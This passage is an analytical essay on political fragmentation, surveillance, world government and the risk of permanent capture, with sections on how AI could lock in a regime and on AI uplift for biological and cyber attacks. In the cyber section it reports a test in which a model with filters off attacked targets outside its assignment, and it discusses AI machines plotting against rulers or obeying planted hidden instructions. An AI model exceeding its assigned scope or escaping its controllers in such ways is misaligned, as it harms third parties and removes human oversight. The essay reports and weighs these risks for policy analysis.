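The Inquisition forbade Galileo to publish after his trial in 1633, but a printer in Leiden published his last major book on physics five years later. Thomas Hobbes fled to Paris in 1640 and wrote *Leviathan* there. The book offended the exiled royalists around him, and he went home to England.

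In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel argues similarly, on a larger scale, that Europe's lasting division was essential to modern economic growth. No empire ruled most of Europe again after Rome fell, whereas China repeatedly reunified.

Economists have tested parts of this argument, though they can't observe how Europe would have developed under a single ruler. David de la Croix and colleagues, in *The Academic Market and the Rise of Universities in Medieval and Early Modern Europe*, collected data on thousands of scholars between 1000 and 1800. Better scholars moved further and cared more about the quality of the university they moved to. This supports Mokyr's claim that Europe had a single market for talent, but not necessarily his claim that the market depended on having many rulers.

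*Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, by Melanie Meng Xue and Mark Koyama, studies the effects of persecuting people for allegedly subversive writing in Qing China between 1660 and 1788. It compares places that suffered a persecution with places that did not, before and after it. The number of local charities in the affected places fell by an average of 38 per cent in each following decade. People apparently stopped organising even for harmless purposes. An accused writer's colleagues could not easily carry on beyond the emperor's reach, although the study doesn't measure how much that contributed to the decline.

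Italy was politically divided, but the Catholic Church could ban books in all its states. Fabio Blasutto and David de la Croix modelled the effects in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (2023), using the publications of Italian scholars from 1400 to 1750. They estimate that censorship cut output per scholar by about 30 per cent on a logarithmic scale. They attribute about half the loss to talented people choosing safer subjects, an effect that would not show up in any list of banned books. The estimate depends on their model, but it suggests that having many governments offers little protection if they all enforce the same list.

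The philosopher Giordano Bruno, for example, lived in Geneva, Paris, London and several German cities before he returned to Italy. Venice arrested him in 1592 and handed him to Rome, where the Inquisition burned him in 1600.

The fragmentation thesis has other weaknesses. India was also divided for long periods without an industrial revolution, and critics give more weight to coal, colonies or the rule of law as explanations. Division also brought frequent war. The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth of the people of the Holy Roman Empire.

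### Rivalry as a reason to watch people

Rival states also give one another reasons for surveillance. After East Germany improved relations with West Germany in the early 1970s, many more Western visitors, journalists and letters arrived. The Stasi saw each of them as a possible channel for spies and dissent, and expanded in response. In the United States, the FBI began its secret COINTELPRO operations in 1956 against the Communist Party, which had links to Moscow, and later turned them on civil rights leaders.

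When Caplan summarised his argument in 2005, a reader named Herb Kahler objected on Econlib that a world government would have no foreign enemy, so a would-be despot would lack the usual excuse for extraordinary powers. This is a good point about foreign enemies, but governments also find enemies at home, as China did in Xinjiang. A world authority set up to stop mass murderers would always have that excuse.

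*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combines about 9,000 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. Local police bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

It is hard to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not how angry they are. Weather that normally brought people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology than elsewhere. They conclude that the technology helped to suppress protest, but the evidence is indirect, and those places may have differed in other ways, such as having more police.

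Firms that won police contracts also benefited, producing about 49 per cent more software products over the following two years, including products for commercial customers. The economists attribute the increase to the large amounts of data that firms get access to through police work, which they can use to improve their other products.

In his fourth premise, Caplan expects a closed and oppressive state to fall behind, but repression seems to have helped Chinese facial recognition firms innovate. The same country might still lose ground in other fields, where researchers need to argue freely. Even so, a rival state cannot count on surveillance to hold back the state that does it.

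In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists studied 1,636 international deals in AI technology with buyers in 136 countries. Chinese firms made 201 deals involving facial recognition, and American firms made 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy this technology from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. The economists did not find the same pattern in AI bought from the United States or in other advanced technologies bought from China.

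The purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions. That doesn't prove the cameras caused the decline, since a government planning a crackdown might order cameras first. A small contract also counts the same as a national system. But if one country produces surveillance equipment cheaply and others want it, competition can spread the methods of a surveillance state without conquest. American firms sell the technology too, so rivalry between the two countries may simply give an autocrat a choice of suppliers.

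### Competition that nobody directs

Guive Assadi takes this worry much further in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition moves the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die, though they never collectively decided to give up their way of life.

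Assadi names three conditions that might prevent such a future:

- A world government could ban practices that people dislike but that give whoever adopts them an advantage.
- Strong coordination among states could do the same without a common ruler. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey, for example, shared out fishing spots by lot, rotated them daily and policed the arrangement themselves.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a state could ignore its competitors, as the people of remote islands once could.

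If an evolutionary future is certain without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, it is at least as likely as the absence of all three. Someone might put the chance of no world government at 70 per cent, the chance of no strong coordination in that case at 60 per cent, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage given both at 50 per cent. Multiplying these gives a minimum of 21 per cent. Assadi wants to show that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence about at least one of the three conditions, and he doesn't defend any particular figures.

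The argument is weakest in assuming that competition eliminates practices that put states at a disadvantage. Assadi admits that many such practices survive today. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He suspects that this is temporary, because fast growth and rapid technological change have given competition little time to eliminate weaker practices. That is plausible, but it is a guess about a very distant future.

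Assadi's reasoning implies that competition between states doesn't reliably protect their citizens from surveillance. If watching people closely makes a state stronger, its rivals may have to copy it or lose, and every country could end up with a regime that its citizens and even its rulers would have rejected. If surveillance makes a state weaker, competition will tend to remove it. The Soviet Union's history suggests that surveillance weakens a state, while the case of the Chinese software firms suggests that it can strengthen one. Assadi isn't recommending a world government, since he leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be good or bad and warns that trying to prevent one could create serious dangers.

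### If rulers no longer need skilled people

Competition has restrained rulers partly because good weapons and a productive economy require engineers who know what foreigners are doing and are willing to work hard. If AI systems could do that work, a ruler could isolate the whole population and still keep up with his rivals. He would no longer face the choice Caplan describes between exposure to foreign ideas and weakness, even if there were still two hundred states.

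Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers, and that AI could remove that dependence. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares a government that gets its revenue from AI with one that gets it from oil, since neither would have much financial reason to invest in its people.

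Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a government depends less on its people. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no such general effect in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which followed countries over much longer periods. Even an oil state needs soldiers and administrators, whom AI might replace, so the comparison may understate what AI could do.

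Caplan himself doubts that automation will make human workers unnecessary. On the Utilitarian Podcast he said that it has been destroying particular jobs for centuries without ending full employment, and that a person's work would still be worth something even if a robot were ten times as productive. If he is right, rulers will go on needing people and his argument about successors still holds. But a ruler might escape much of that dependence by replacing only the scientists, programmers and officers whose loss would hurt him most, while everyone else carried on working with very little bargaining power.

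In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says that AI could help a dictator find and break up resistance, and that an AI system that outlived him could keep pursuing his aims. A state far ahead in AI might also conquer its rivals or threaten them into obedience. 80,000 Hours thinks none of this is especially likely, and puts the chance of a lasting totalitarian regime below 1 per cent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

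AI would weaken some of the four pressures more than others. A regime that didn't need willing workers could ignore their envy of a freer country, and would lose less when an engineer fled. Rival armies would matter as much as before, or more if AI made sudden attacks easier. Economic rivalry would continue, but states would compete for chips, electricity and the best AI models instead of talented people. A country that made the chips could refuse to sell them, as the United States has refused to sell China its most advanced ones since 2022. That would give the seller power over the regime, but the regime could no longer improve its position by treating its own people better.

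## What changes when no outside remains

Edward Gibbon had made most of the argument about what changes when no outside remains by 1776. In Project Gutenberg's *History Of The Decline And Fall*, he lists what restrained a tyrant in the divided Europe of his day: the example of other rulers, the fear of criticism, the advice of allies and the threat from enemies. Anyone who angered such a tyrant could cross a border, make a new career, complain freely and perhaps take revenge. A Roman had no such escape, because the empire covered the known world and had become "a safe and dreary prison" for the emperor's enemies. Beyond the frontier lay deserts, hostile tribes, and dependent kings who would happily return a fugitive to please the emperor.

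Gibbon's list includes every outside remedy except foreign courts. But he exaggerated Rome's reach, since the Parthian empire lay to the east. The Roman biographer Suetonius reports that about twenty years after Nero's death, the Parthians strongly supported a man who claimed to be Nero and gave him up only reluctantly. Under a world regime, there would be no outside power to offer such support.

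### Kant, Arendt and Bostrom

Immanuel Kant argues in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that despotism brings peace by weakening everyone, "on the graveyard of freedom", while independent states can reach it through a balance of power and vigorous competition. He also doubts that one government could rule the world for long. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, he expects laws to lose their force as a government's territory grows, until a "soulless despotism" collapses into anarchy.

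Kant's universal monarchy is therefore terrible but not permanent, which counts against the claim that a single global regime might last for ever. But he was writing when a government's orders travelled by horse and ship. Cameras and instant communication remove much of the weakness he expected to bring the despotism down.

Kant's ideal was a world republic of free and equal people, and Pauline Kleingeld's *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) connects his fear of despotism with a world state created by force. Bostrom comes close to the arrangement Kant feared most when he allows in his paper that a single superpower could meet the need for global governance if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

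The political theorist Hannah Arendt was stateless for 17 years before she became an American citizen. Berkowitz (2024), in *Tribalism & Cosmopolitanism*, quotes her essay on her teacher Karl Jaspers, which defines a citizen as "a citizen among citizens of a country among countries". Arendt thought a world state would end citizenship altogether. Such a state would control all means of violence, and no other sovereign power would exist to check it.

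Gibbon's comparison of the empire to a prison applies only under a bad emperor, whereas Arendt thought people would lose something even under a mild world state. Her claim is partly true by definition, since nobody can belong to one country among several if there is only one. People who could vote a world government out of office might reasonably feel they were still citizens. Having many countries also doesn't guarantee everyone a place in one, as Arendt's own years of statelessness show.

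Hannah Arendt held that total rule over people's lives requires a single movement to have completely conquered the world, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Hannah Arendt’s Theory of Totalitarianism*. If so, a movement's control is incomplete as long as anything remains outside its rule. This would help explain why a government as secure as North Korea's still punishes people for watching foreign television.

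Bostrom calls a world government a "single point of failure", an engineering term for a part whose breakdown stops the whole system. If a harmful ideology or interest group took control, it might never let anyone try an alternative, so people might never discover that a better system was possible. Bostrom also warns that close surveillance could help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. Elections would be a poor remedy because the majority would win them.

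### A model of capture and recovery

Capture means people take over a regime and use it to keep power or oppress others. A simple model with invented numbers shows why losing the outside could matter even if it didn't make capture more likely.

Suppose that each year a free state has a 1 per cent chance of capture and a captured state has a 4 per cent chance of recovery. Over a long period, captures and recoveries must balance. If *s* is the share of time the state spends captured, then 1 × (1 − *s*) = 4 × *s*, which gives *s* = 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. Each spell of capture lasts 25 years on average.

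Now suppose the state is a single global regime, and the loss of refuges, foreign witnesses and rivals cuts the yearly chance of recovery to 0.25 per cent. Each spell of capture then lasts 400 years on average, and the share of time captured rises to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent. The table adds a regime that never recovers. All three regimes start free and have the same 1 per cent yearly chance of capture.

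| Yearly chance of recovery | Average length of capture | Long-run share of time captured | Chance of being captured in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 years | 20% | 20% |
| 0.25% | 400 years | 80% | 57% |
| None | For ever | 100% | 63% |

The 63 per cent in the last row is the chance that a democratic world government becomes a dictatorship at least once in a century. It corrects the figure for the example in Somin's Cato Institute essay. Whether the government is still a dictatorship in year 100 also depends on the chance of recovery, which the example leaves out. If that chance were 4 per cent each year, the government would probably fall at some point in the century but would probably be democratic at the end.

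The 80 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that recovery becomes sixteen times less likely. If losing the outside only halved the chance of recovery, to 2 per cent, the regime would spend a third of its time captured. Nobody has measured the real effect. Rival states have sometimes hastened reform, but the Soviet thaw after Stalin had mostly domestic causes, so the chance of recovery would probably not fall to zero without rivals.

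If recovery didn't change, the expected share would stay at 20 per cent. In a world of twenty similar states, about four would be captured at any time. An average person could expect to spend a fifth of her life under a captured regime, whether she lived in that world or under one world regime with the same rates, but under the world regime everyone would go through it at the same time. Division would then affect only whether there was somewhere to flee to, and the expected amount of oppression would be the same.

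If twenty states each had a 20 per cent chance of being captured in a given year, independently of one another, at least one would almost always remain as a refuge. The chance of all twenty being captured would be 0.2 to the power of 20, or about one in 95 trillion. But a depression, a world war or a cheap new surveillance technology can hit many countries together. Suppose that in 5 per cent of years a shared shock raises each state's chance of being captured to 80 per cent. All twenty would then be captured in about one year in 1,700, which is still rare but tens of billions of times more likely than if the states were independent. The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted only about a dozen democracies left in 1942. Refuges survived even then, though many of the people who needed them couldn't get in.

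### Somin's and Caplan's guesses

The model uses the same chance of capture for a world regime as for a national one. Somin gives a reason to think this chance is too low for a world regime, which is that most people have never lived in a long-established democracy. He considers the average level of political development today much closer to that of Germany in 1933 or Russia in 1917 than to that of the modern United States or Western Europe. Doubling the yearly chance of capture from 1 to 2 per cent would raise the share of time the regime is captured from 80 to 89 per cent.

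Even so, Somin guesses that a world government would have far less than a 50 per cent chance of becoming totalitarian within a century or two. This guess fits his example, because most dictatorships are not totalitarian.

Caplan's 5 per cent estimate is the chance that a totalitarian world government both arises and lasts a thousand years. If the yearly chance of recovery were 0.25 per cent, a captured regime would have only about an 8 per cent chance of lasting that long. For an even chance, the yearly chance of recovery would have to be about 0.07 per cent. Caplan must therefore expect such a regime to be extraordinarily stable or think one very likely to arise.

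He offered the figure as a guess. In the Econlib post that quotes it, he refers to the "complexity and guesswork" involved and says he has never lost a night's sleep over the danger. The figure is mainly useful for showing how seriously one well-informed critic took the risk. He also suspected that exaggerated fears of catastrophe might lead people to accept a world government.

### Federalism, courts and palace murders

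A world state could have internal checks, such as power divided between regions, independent courts and elections. These checks might make capture less likely, but they would have to work extremely well to make up for slow recovery. If the yearly chance of recovery were 0.25 per cent, the founders would need to cut the yearly chance of capture from 1 per cent to about 0.06 per cent to keep the share of time captured at 20 per cent. That means one capture every 1,600 years on average, whereas the US constitution has been in force for less than 240 years.

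A federation may also be the best option for recovery, because regional governments could shelter critics and resist a captured central government. Somin grants that federalism has often kept national governments less centralised than they would otherwise have been. But central power has tended to grow over time in the United States, Canada and Australia, especially during crises. Politicians also tend to defend regional powers only when it suits their party.

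Germany in 1933 was a federation whose states ran most of the police. Within about six weeks of becoming chancellor, Hitler had used an emergency decree to put his own commissioners in charge of the states that his party didn't already control. A federal world state would need regions that could keep their police and data even in an emergency, because that is when a captured centre would demand them.

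Elections can end a capture without foreign help. In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared an emergency, censored the press and locked up more than 100,000 people without trial. The Supreme Court ruled four to one that detainees could not challenge their imprisonment. In January 1977 she called an election, lost it in March and left office. India had about 15 per cent of the world's population, so this is some evidence that voters could remove a bad government in a very large state.

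A common explanation for Indira Gandhi's decision to hold India's 1977 election is that she expected to win, because newspapers couldn't print criticism and officials told her what she wanted to hear. If so, India owed its return to democracy partly to her poor knowledge of public opinion. A ruler with reliable surveillance of everybody would have foreseen the defeat and not held the election.

Where courts and voters can't stop a ruler, the people closest to him sometimes do. Gibbon describes how the emperor Commodus had so many senators and servants killed that his concubine, his chamberlain and the commander of his guard expected to be next. They gave him poisoned wine and had a wrestler strangle him. By then he had oppressed the empire for thirteen years. His successor, Pertinax, recalled exiles, released prisoners and punished the informers who had denounced innocent people. Eighty-six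 days after Commodus's death, the imperial guards killed Pertinax because they feared he would restore the old discipline.

Earlier, the murder of Domitian in 96 had ended roughly eighty years of mostly terrible emperors and begun the period that Gibbon considered the happiest in human history. So a state with almost no outside could recover, and more than once. But the men who could remove a tyrant could as easily remove a reformer, and neither kind of murder ended the system that gave one man absolute power.

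Factions also need weapons of their own. When Stalin's successors turned on Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, they had army officers arrest him because his own men guarded the Kremlin. A world state with several armed services under separate commanders might have the same protection, but its ruler would have good reason to merge them.

### How AI could make capture last

The Roman emperor Commodus was vulnerable to assassination because he depended on servants and guards. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that dictators still depend on supporters who might abandon them, and that AI could end this dependence. Robot soldiers and police built to obey one person would not refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems could also do the bureaucracy's work, search surveillance data for dissenters and perhaps detect lies reliably.

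These tools would help a dictator survive, but he would eventually die, and his successors might want something different. Lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can reverse for a very long time, also requires a way to preserve his aims. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare AI with constitutions and scriptures, which have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy them unchanged. People still have to interpret those texts, and each generation may read them differently. An AI system could be copied exactly and also do the interpreting itself.

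MacAskill and Moorhouse call *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, the best extended discussion of the subject. Its mechanism is roughly as follows:

1. The founders of a regime build AI systems that understand and share their aims.
2. They store many copies in different places, so that the regime can detect a damaged copy and repair it from the others.
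3. Working copies run the government and its security forces.
4. When a new question comes up, the regime runs an original copy to find out how the founders' aims apply to it.
5. If a working copy starts to behave differently from the originals, the regime replaces it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution like this could pursue the same aims for millions of years or more if it were strong enough to defeat any challenger. In the model, the yearly chance of recovery would fall almost to zero. Any yearly chance of capture that stayed above zero would eventually lead to permanent capture.

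The mechanism works only if the founders can make the AI systems loyal. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that there is no widely accepted solution to aligning and controlling advanced AI. If a dictator replaced his guards with machines he couldn't control, the machines could plot against him more cleverly than the guards could. Automated forces could also obey the wrong person if an insider planted hidden instructions or a hacker took them over. A world regime would have no foreign enemies to attempt this, but it would still have insiders. The claim about millions of years also rests on argument alone, since nobody has kept an institution's aims fixed for even a small fraction of that time.

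The same methods might protect a good constitution. Founders could build AI police that refused illegal orders from anybody, including the head of government. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a similar arrangement for treaties, in which two countries verifiably restrict their automated armies so that neither can break the agreement, even if both later regret it. Inside a world state, such police might prevent more captures than any court could, because a dictator can dismiss judges. They may be the most promising internal check, but they may also be the hardest to repair. They would preserve the founders' mistakes, and whoever controlled the updates could add exceptions.

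MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to make a world government more likely. One country or alliance might grow more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger global institutions to manage very rapid technological change. The world government's constitution could last an extremely long time with AI to enforce it and no competing states.

### The case for a world state

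Some scholars welcome a world state or expect one. The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that one is inevitable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him, increasingly destructive weapons make states too vulnerable to stay independent, and people and groups will keep struggling until a common authority recognises them all as equals. On this view, a world tyranny should be unstable because the people it humiliated would keep resisting.

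That could be true in the very long run, but people living under the tyranny still wouldn't know how long they would have to wait. Wendt expects powerful states to give way partly because weaker opponents, such as al-Qaeda and North Korea, are acquiring greater means of violence. A global surveillance regime set up under the universal-coverage argument would exist largely to keep such means from small groups. It would protect everyone from terrorists, but it would also remove one of the pressures that Wendt expects to make rulers listen.

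Wendt's world state would not have to abolish national armies or give one leader the final decision. Separate armies would make it easier to resist a captured central government, but they would also make civil war possible. The philosopher John Rawls, following Kant, rejected world government because he expected either a global despotism or a fragile empire with frequent civil strife. Probably no design would remove both dangers, since the weapons that let a region resist a tyrant would also let it resist a legitimate government.

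Luis Cabrera argues for a world state on grounds of justice in *Political Theory of Global Justice* (2004). National governments answer to their own citizens and have little reason to help people born in poorer countries, so he favours democratic institutions above them that could make rich countries share more. This is a serious reply to anyone who treats the present system as a safe default, because the right to leave is worth little to someone no country will admit. A just world state might improve billions of lives, which is a reason to accept some risk of capture, but Cabrera's argument doesn't show that capture would be less likely or end sooner. A captured world state would also control the taxes and officials that he wanted for redistribution.

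The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes dividing ultimate authority among several levels of government, so that a world body would have the final say on some subjects and states on others. This protects against capture better than a promise of good central government, because people who seized the world body would still not control the states. How far monitoring could be divided in this way is a separate question.

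### A body with one task

Defenders of stronger global institutions often reply that they don't want a world state. Bostrom says the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only institutions that can reliably settle problems on which civilisation depends, such as great-power war and arms races in weapons of mass destruction. These institutions would not need the power to make states cooperate on most other issues. The World Trade Organization has a narrow mandate, and even Somin agrees that it puts only modest limits on national sovereignty.

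However, a narrow task can require broad powers. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision. Its job would have been narrower than that of a national government, which also runs schools and hospitals. But he wanted it to have sole control of offensive weapons, so whoever captured it could have threatened every country.

Somin similarly argues that fear of retaliation now deters states from using nuclear weapons, whereas a tyrannical world government with the only arsenal could destroy a rebellious city without that fear. He also worries that strong global institutions might gradually become a world state "in all but name", and that voters would be slower to notice the danger if nobody called it a government.

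What people could do with an institution after capturing it is a better test than how many tasks it has. Someone who took over the secretariat of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could publish false figures about refrigerants, but governments could ignore them. Someone who took over a body that watched every laboratory could protect a friend's weapons programme or invent evidence against an enemy. If that body had to ask national police to make arrests, its captors would still need the help of governments they didn't control. If it had its own police and could enter any building in any country, it would have most of the powers of a world state, even with only one task.

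## Why preventing catastrophe might require covering every country

Anyone who wants an authority with access to every laboratory on Earth has to explain why access to most laboratories would not be enough, since many kinds of protection work well with a few countries missing. The argument for complete coverage depends on how separate efforts combine and on what attackers do once they are watched.

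### Weakest links and sums

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) imagined an island where each family builds the sea wall along its own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so if three families build walls of 3, 2 and 1 metres, everybody has 1 metre of protection. He called this the weakest-link rule, because the least protected participant determines everyone's safety. If the families were instead adding sandbags to a common pile, gifts of 3, 2 and 1 would make 6, and a family that gave nothing would do only limited harm. He also described a best-shot rule, under which only the largest effort counts, as when several teams look for one cure.

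*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) sorts the problems that countries share in a similar way, and Anomaly's (2009) review of the book gives some of the examples. Eradicating polio requires every country to take part. Slowing climate change takes the combined efforts of many countries, but Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter much. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody.

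Hirshleifer found that people left to themselves come closer to providing enough protection in a weakest-link problem than when contributions simply add up. A family that skimps on its sea wall lowers the protection for the whole island, including itself, so it can't rely on its neighbours' work. He thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters.

If stopping a catastrophic weapon is a weakest-link problem, most governments should want to control it at home without being forced. The difficult cases are governments that think the danger is exaggerated, can't afford the controls, or don't control their own territory. Barrett suggests that every country has a reason to help failed states control such weapons. Money and training might bring in many of the holdouts (states that stay outside a control regime or don't enforce it), but probably not a government that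 objects on principle.

### Bostrom's claim about a single state

Bostrom asks the reader to suppose that one malicious use of some biotechnology could start a pandemic that killed billions of people. In that case, he writes, it would be "unacceptable if even a single state fails" to set up continuous surveillance and control of its citizens. A state might refuse because it valued personal freedom or because its constitution protected privacy, but Bostrom would still call it a delinquent member of the international community. He compares such a state, however well run in other ways, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

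Bostrom makes this claim about biology because a disease spreads by itself. Suppose five people with moderate skills could build one bulky nuclear bomb in a year. He thinks most cities might survive, since each bomb destroys one place. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

Bostrom allows a state to use "whatever other mechanisms" would prevent malicious use with virtually perfect reliability, though people who quote the passage often leave out this bracketed phrase. He requires every state to achieve that level of prevention, and surveillance is one way to do it. A country where nobody could obtain the necessary materials would meet his requirement without using freedom tags.

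### What happens when attackers move

Suppose, for illustration, that each of 200 countries has a 0.1 per cent chance every year of being where a catastrophe starts. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. If 190 of the countries adopt perfect controls, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent, all of it from the ten uncovered countries.

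So each additional country covered removes a little of the risk, as in the sandbag example. This is not yet a weakest-link problem, even though one attack would ruin everybody.

Displacement, the share of would-be attackers who move to a holdout when their own country is covered, changes this. The 190 covered countries originally accounted for 19 percentage points of risk. If half of that moves, 9.5 points are spread over the ten holdouts, which raises each one's yearly chance from 0.1 to 1.05 per cent and brings the total to about 10 per cent. If all of it moves, the total returns to 18 per cent and the controls have not reduced the risk.

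| Share of attackers who move | Ten holdouts | One holdout | No holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| A tenth | 3% | 2% | 0 |
| Half | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| All | 18% | 18% | 0 |

If half the attackers move, bringing in nine of the ten holdouts hardly reduces the risk, because those who move all go to the tenth. Covering that last country then removes almost all the risk. Bostrom describes this situation, and he is right that even one refusal would be very dangerous in it. If few attackers move, covering most countries removes most of the risk. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls the cases in between "weaker-link" problems, of which Hirshleifer's sea wall is the extreme case.

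The table optimistically assumes that controls work perfectly wherever they exist. If all 200 countries joined a system that missed one attack in twenty, the yearly risk would be about 1 per cent, the same as with ten holdouts and no displacement. A campaign to bring in the last few states could easily take more resources, and achieve less, than improving the controls everywhere else. A yearly risk of 1 per cent is still unsafe because it makes a catastrophe more likely than not over a century, which is why Bostrom insists on near-perfect reliability.

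### Where attackers have gone

There are too few would-be mass murderers to measure displacement among them, but some have worked on weapons abroad. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia in 1993 and apparently tested nerve gas on sheep there, two years before it released the gas in the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda tried to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar while the Taliban ruled Afghanistan.

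Aum nevertheless did most of its work in Japan, where the police were reluctant to investigate a religious group. For its tests it chose a rich, stable country with plenty of empty land. Al-Qaeda had a friendly government but very little scientific infrastructure, and it did not produce a usable biological weapon. A holdout is useful to an attacker only if it also has electricity, equipment, suppliers and perhaps other scientists. Stewart Patrick's *Weak Links*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly argues that most failed states endanger mainly their own people, and that threats to other countries are at least as likely to come from stronger developing countries.

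Preventing ordinary crime in one place often doesn't push it to another. In 2009, the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention schemes. They found displacement in about a quarter of the comparisons, and found about as often that crime also fell nearby. But while a burglar may give up when he finds a locked door, someone willing to die to end civilisation may well be willing to travel to another country. Displacement is therefore probably higher among such attackers than among burglars, though their need for a working laboratory should keep it well below 100 per cent. It would rise if AI let them work without skilled colleagues.

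### Biology

Laboratory work is hard for beginners, and AI did not make it much easier in the one large randomised trial so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the making of a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

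Still, for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

Reports that the trial proves AI doesn't help overstate the result. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also tested beginners, not trained biologists, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. However, the participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without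 attracting attention.

The models have improved since, and their makers are now less reassuring. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. It said "we cannot make that same assurance" about its current models, according to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. In June, it had said that its Mythos 5 model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but had judged that the model did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

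Failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists, and no published laboratory trial has yet tested beginners using 2026 models. The evidence so far suggests that AI is more worrying when used by people who already have training and equipment, who are also the people most likely to be working for a state.

In May 2026 a scientist used Claude to prepare a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Such work can help vaccine developers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic became more worried when it found signs that the research was for a military body. If every government watched its own citizens perfectly, national police forces would stop private attackers at most. A project like this could still go ahead, because the scientist's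 own government might be paying for it.

### Cyberattacks

The premise that attackers can work from a country outside the regime is easy to accept for cyberattacks. A hacker needs a computer and an internet connection, and can attack a hospital in Ohio from a flat in almost any country. Nearly all cyberattacks could shift to countries outside the regime, since the hacker may not have to move.

AI has also advanced faster in hacking than in laboratory biology, where somebody still has to do the physical work. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, which roughly means that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The public version refuses advanced requests of this kind. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version with the filters for such requests switched off. In 29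 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers, compared with 6 per cent for an older OpenAI model.

Those targets were not real, so the test can't show how often an attack would succeed against defenders who fought back. The test does suggest that a small group with such a model could attempt things that used to take a large team. It also complicates the argument for watching people, since watching everyone with bad intentions would still miss an attack that no person intended.

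The premise that one attack is enough to cause catastrophe is much weaker for cyber than for a pandemic. NotPetya, a piece of Russian malware aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world by itself and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. That is a tiny fraction of world output and far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Engineers can also repair computers and restore backups. Many simultaneous attacks on power grids might come closer to devastation, but most attacks that small groups can now make fall far short of it. The need to cover every country is therefore not established for cyber, even though hackers could be anywhere.

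### Controlling a scarce input

If attackers need something that only a few suppliers can provide, governments can watch the suppliers and leave most people alone. This works for real nuclear weapons, but it wouldn't work for Bostrom's imagined bomb made of glass and metal. For biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a machine for it. Many suppliers already screen orders, though most countries don't require them to.

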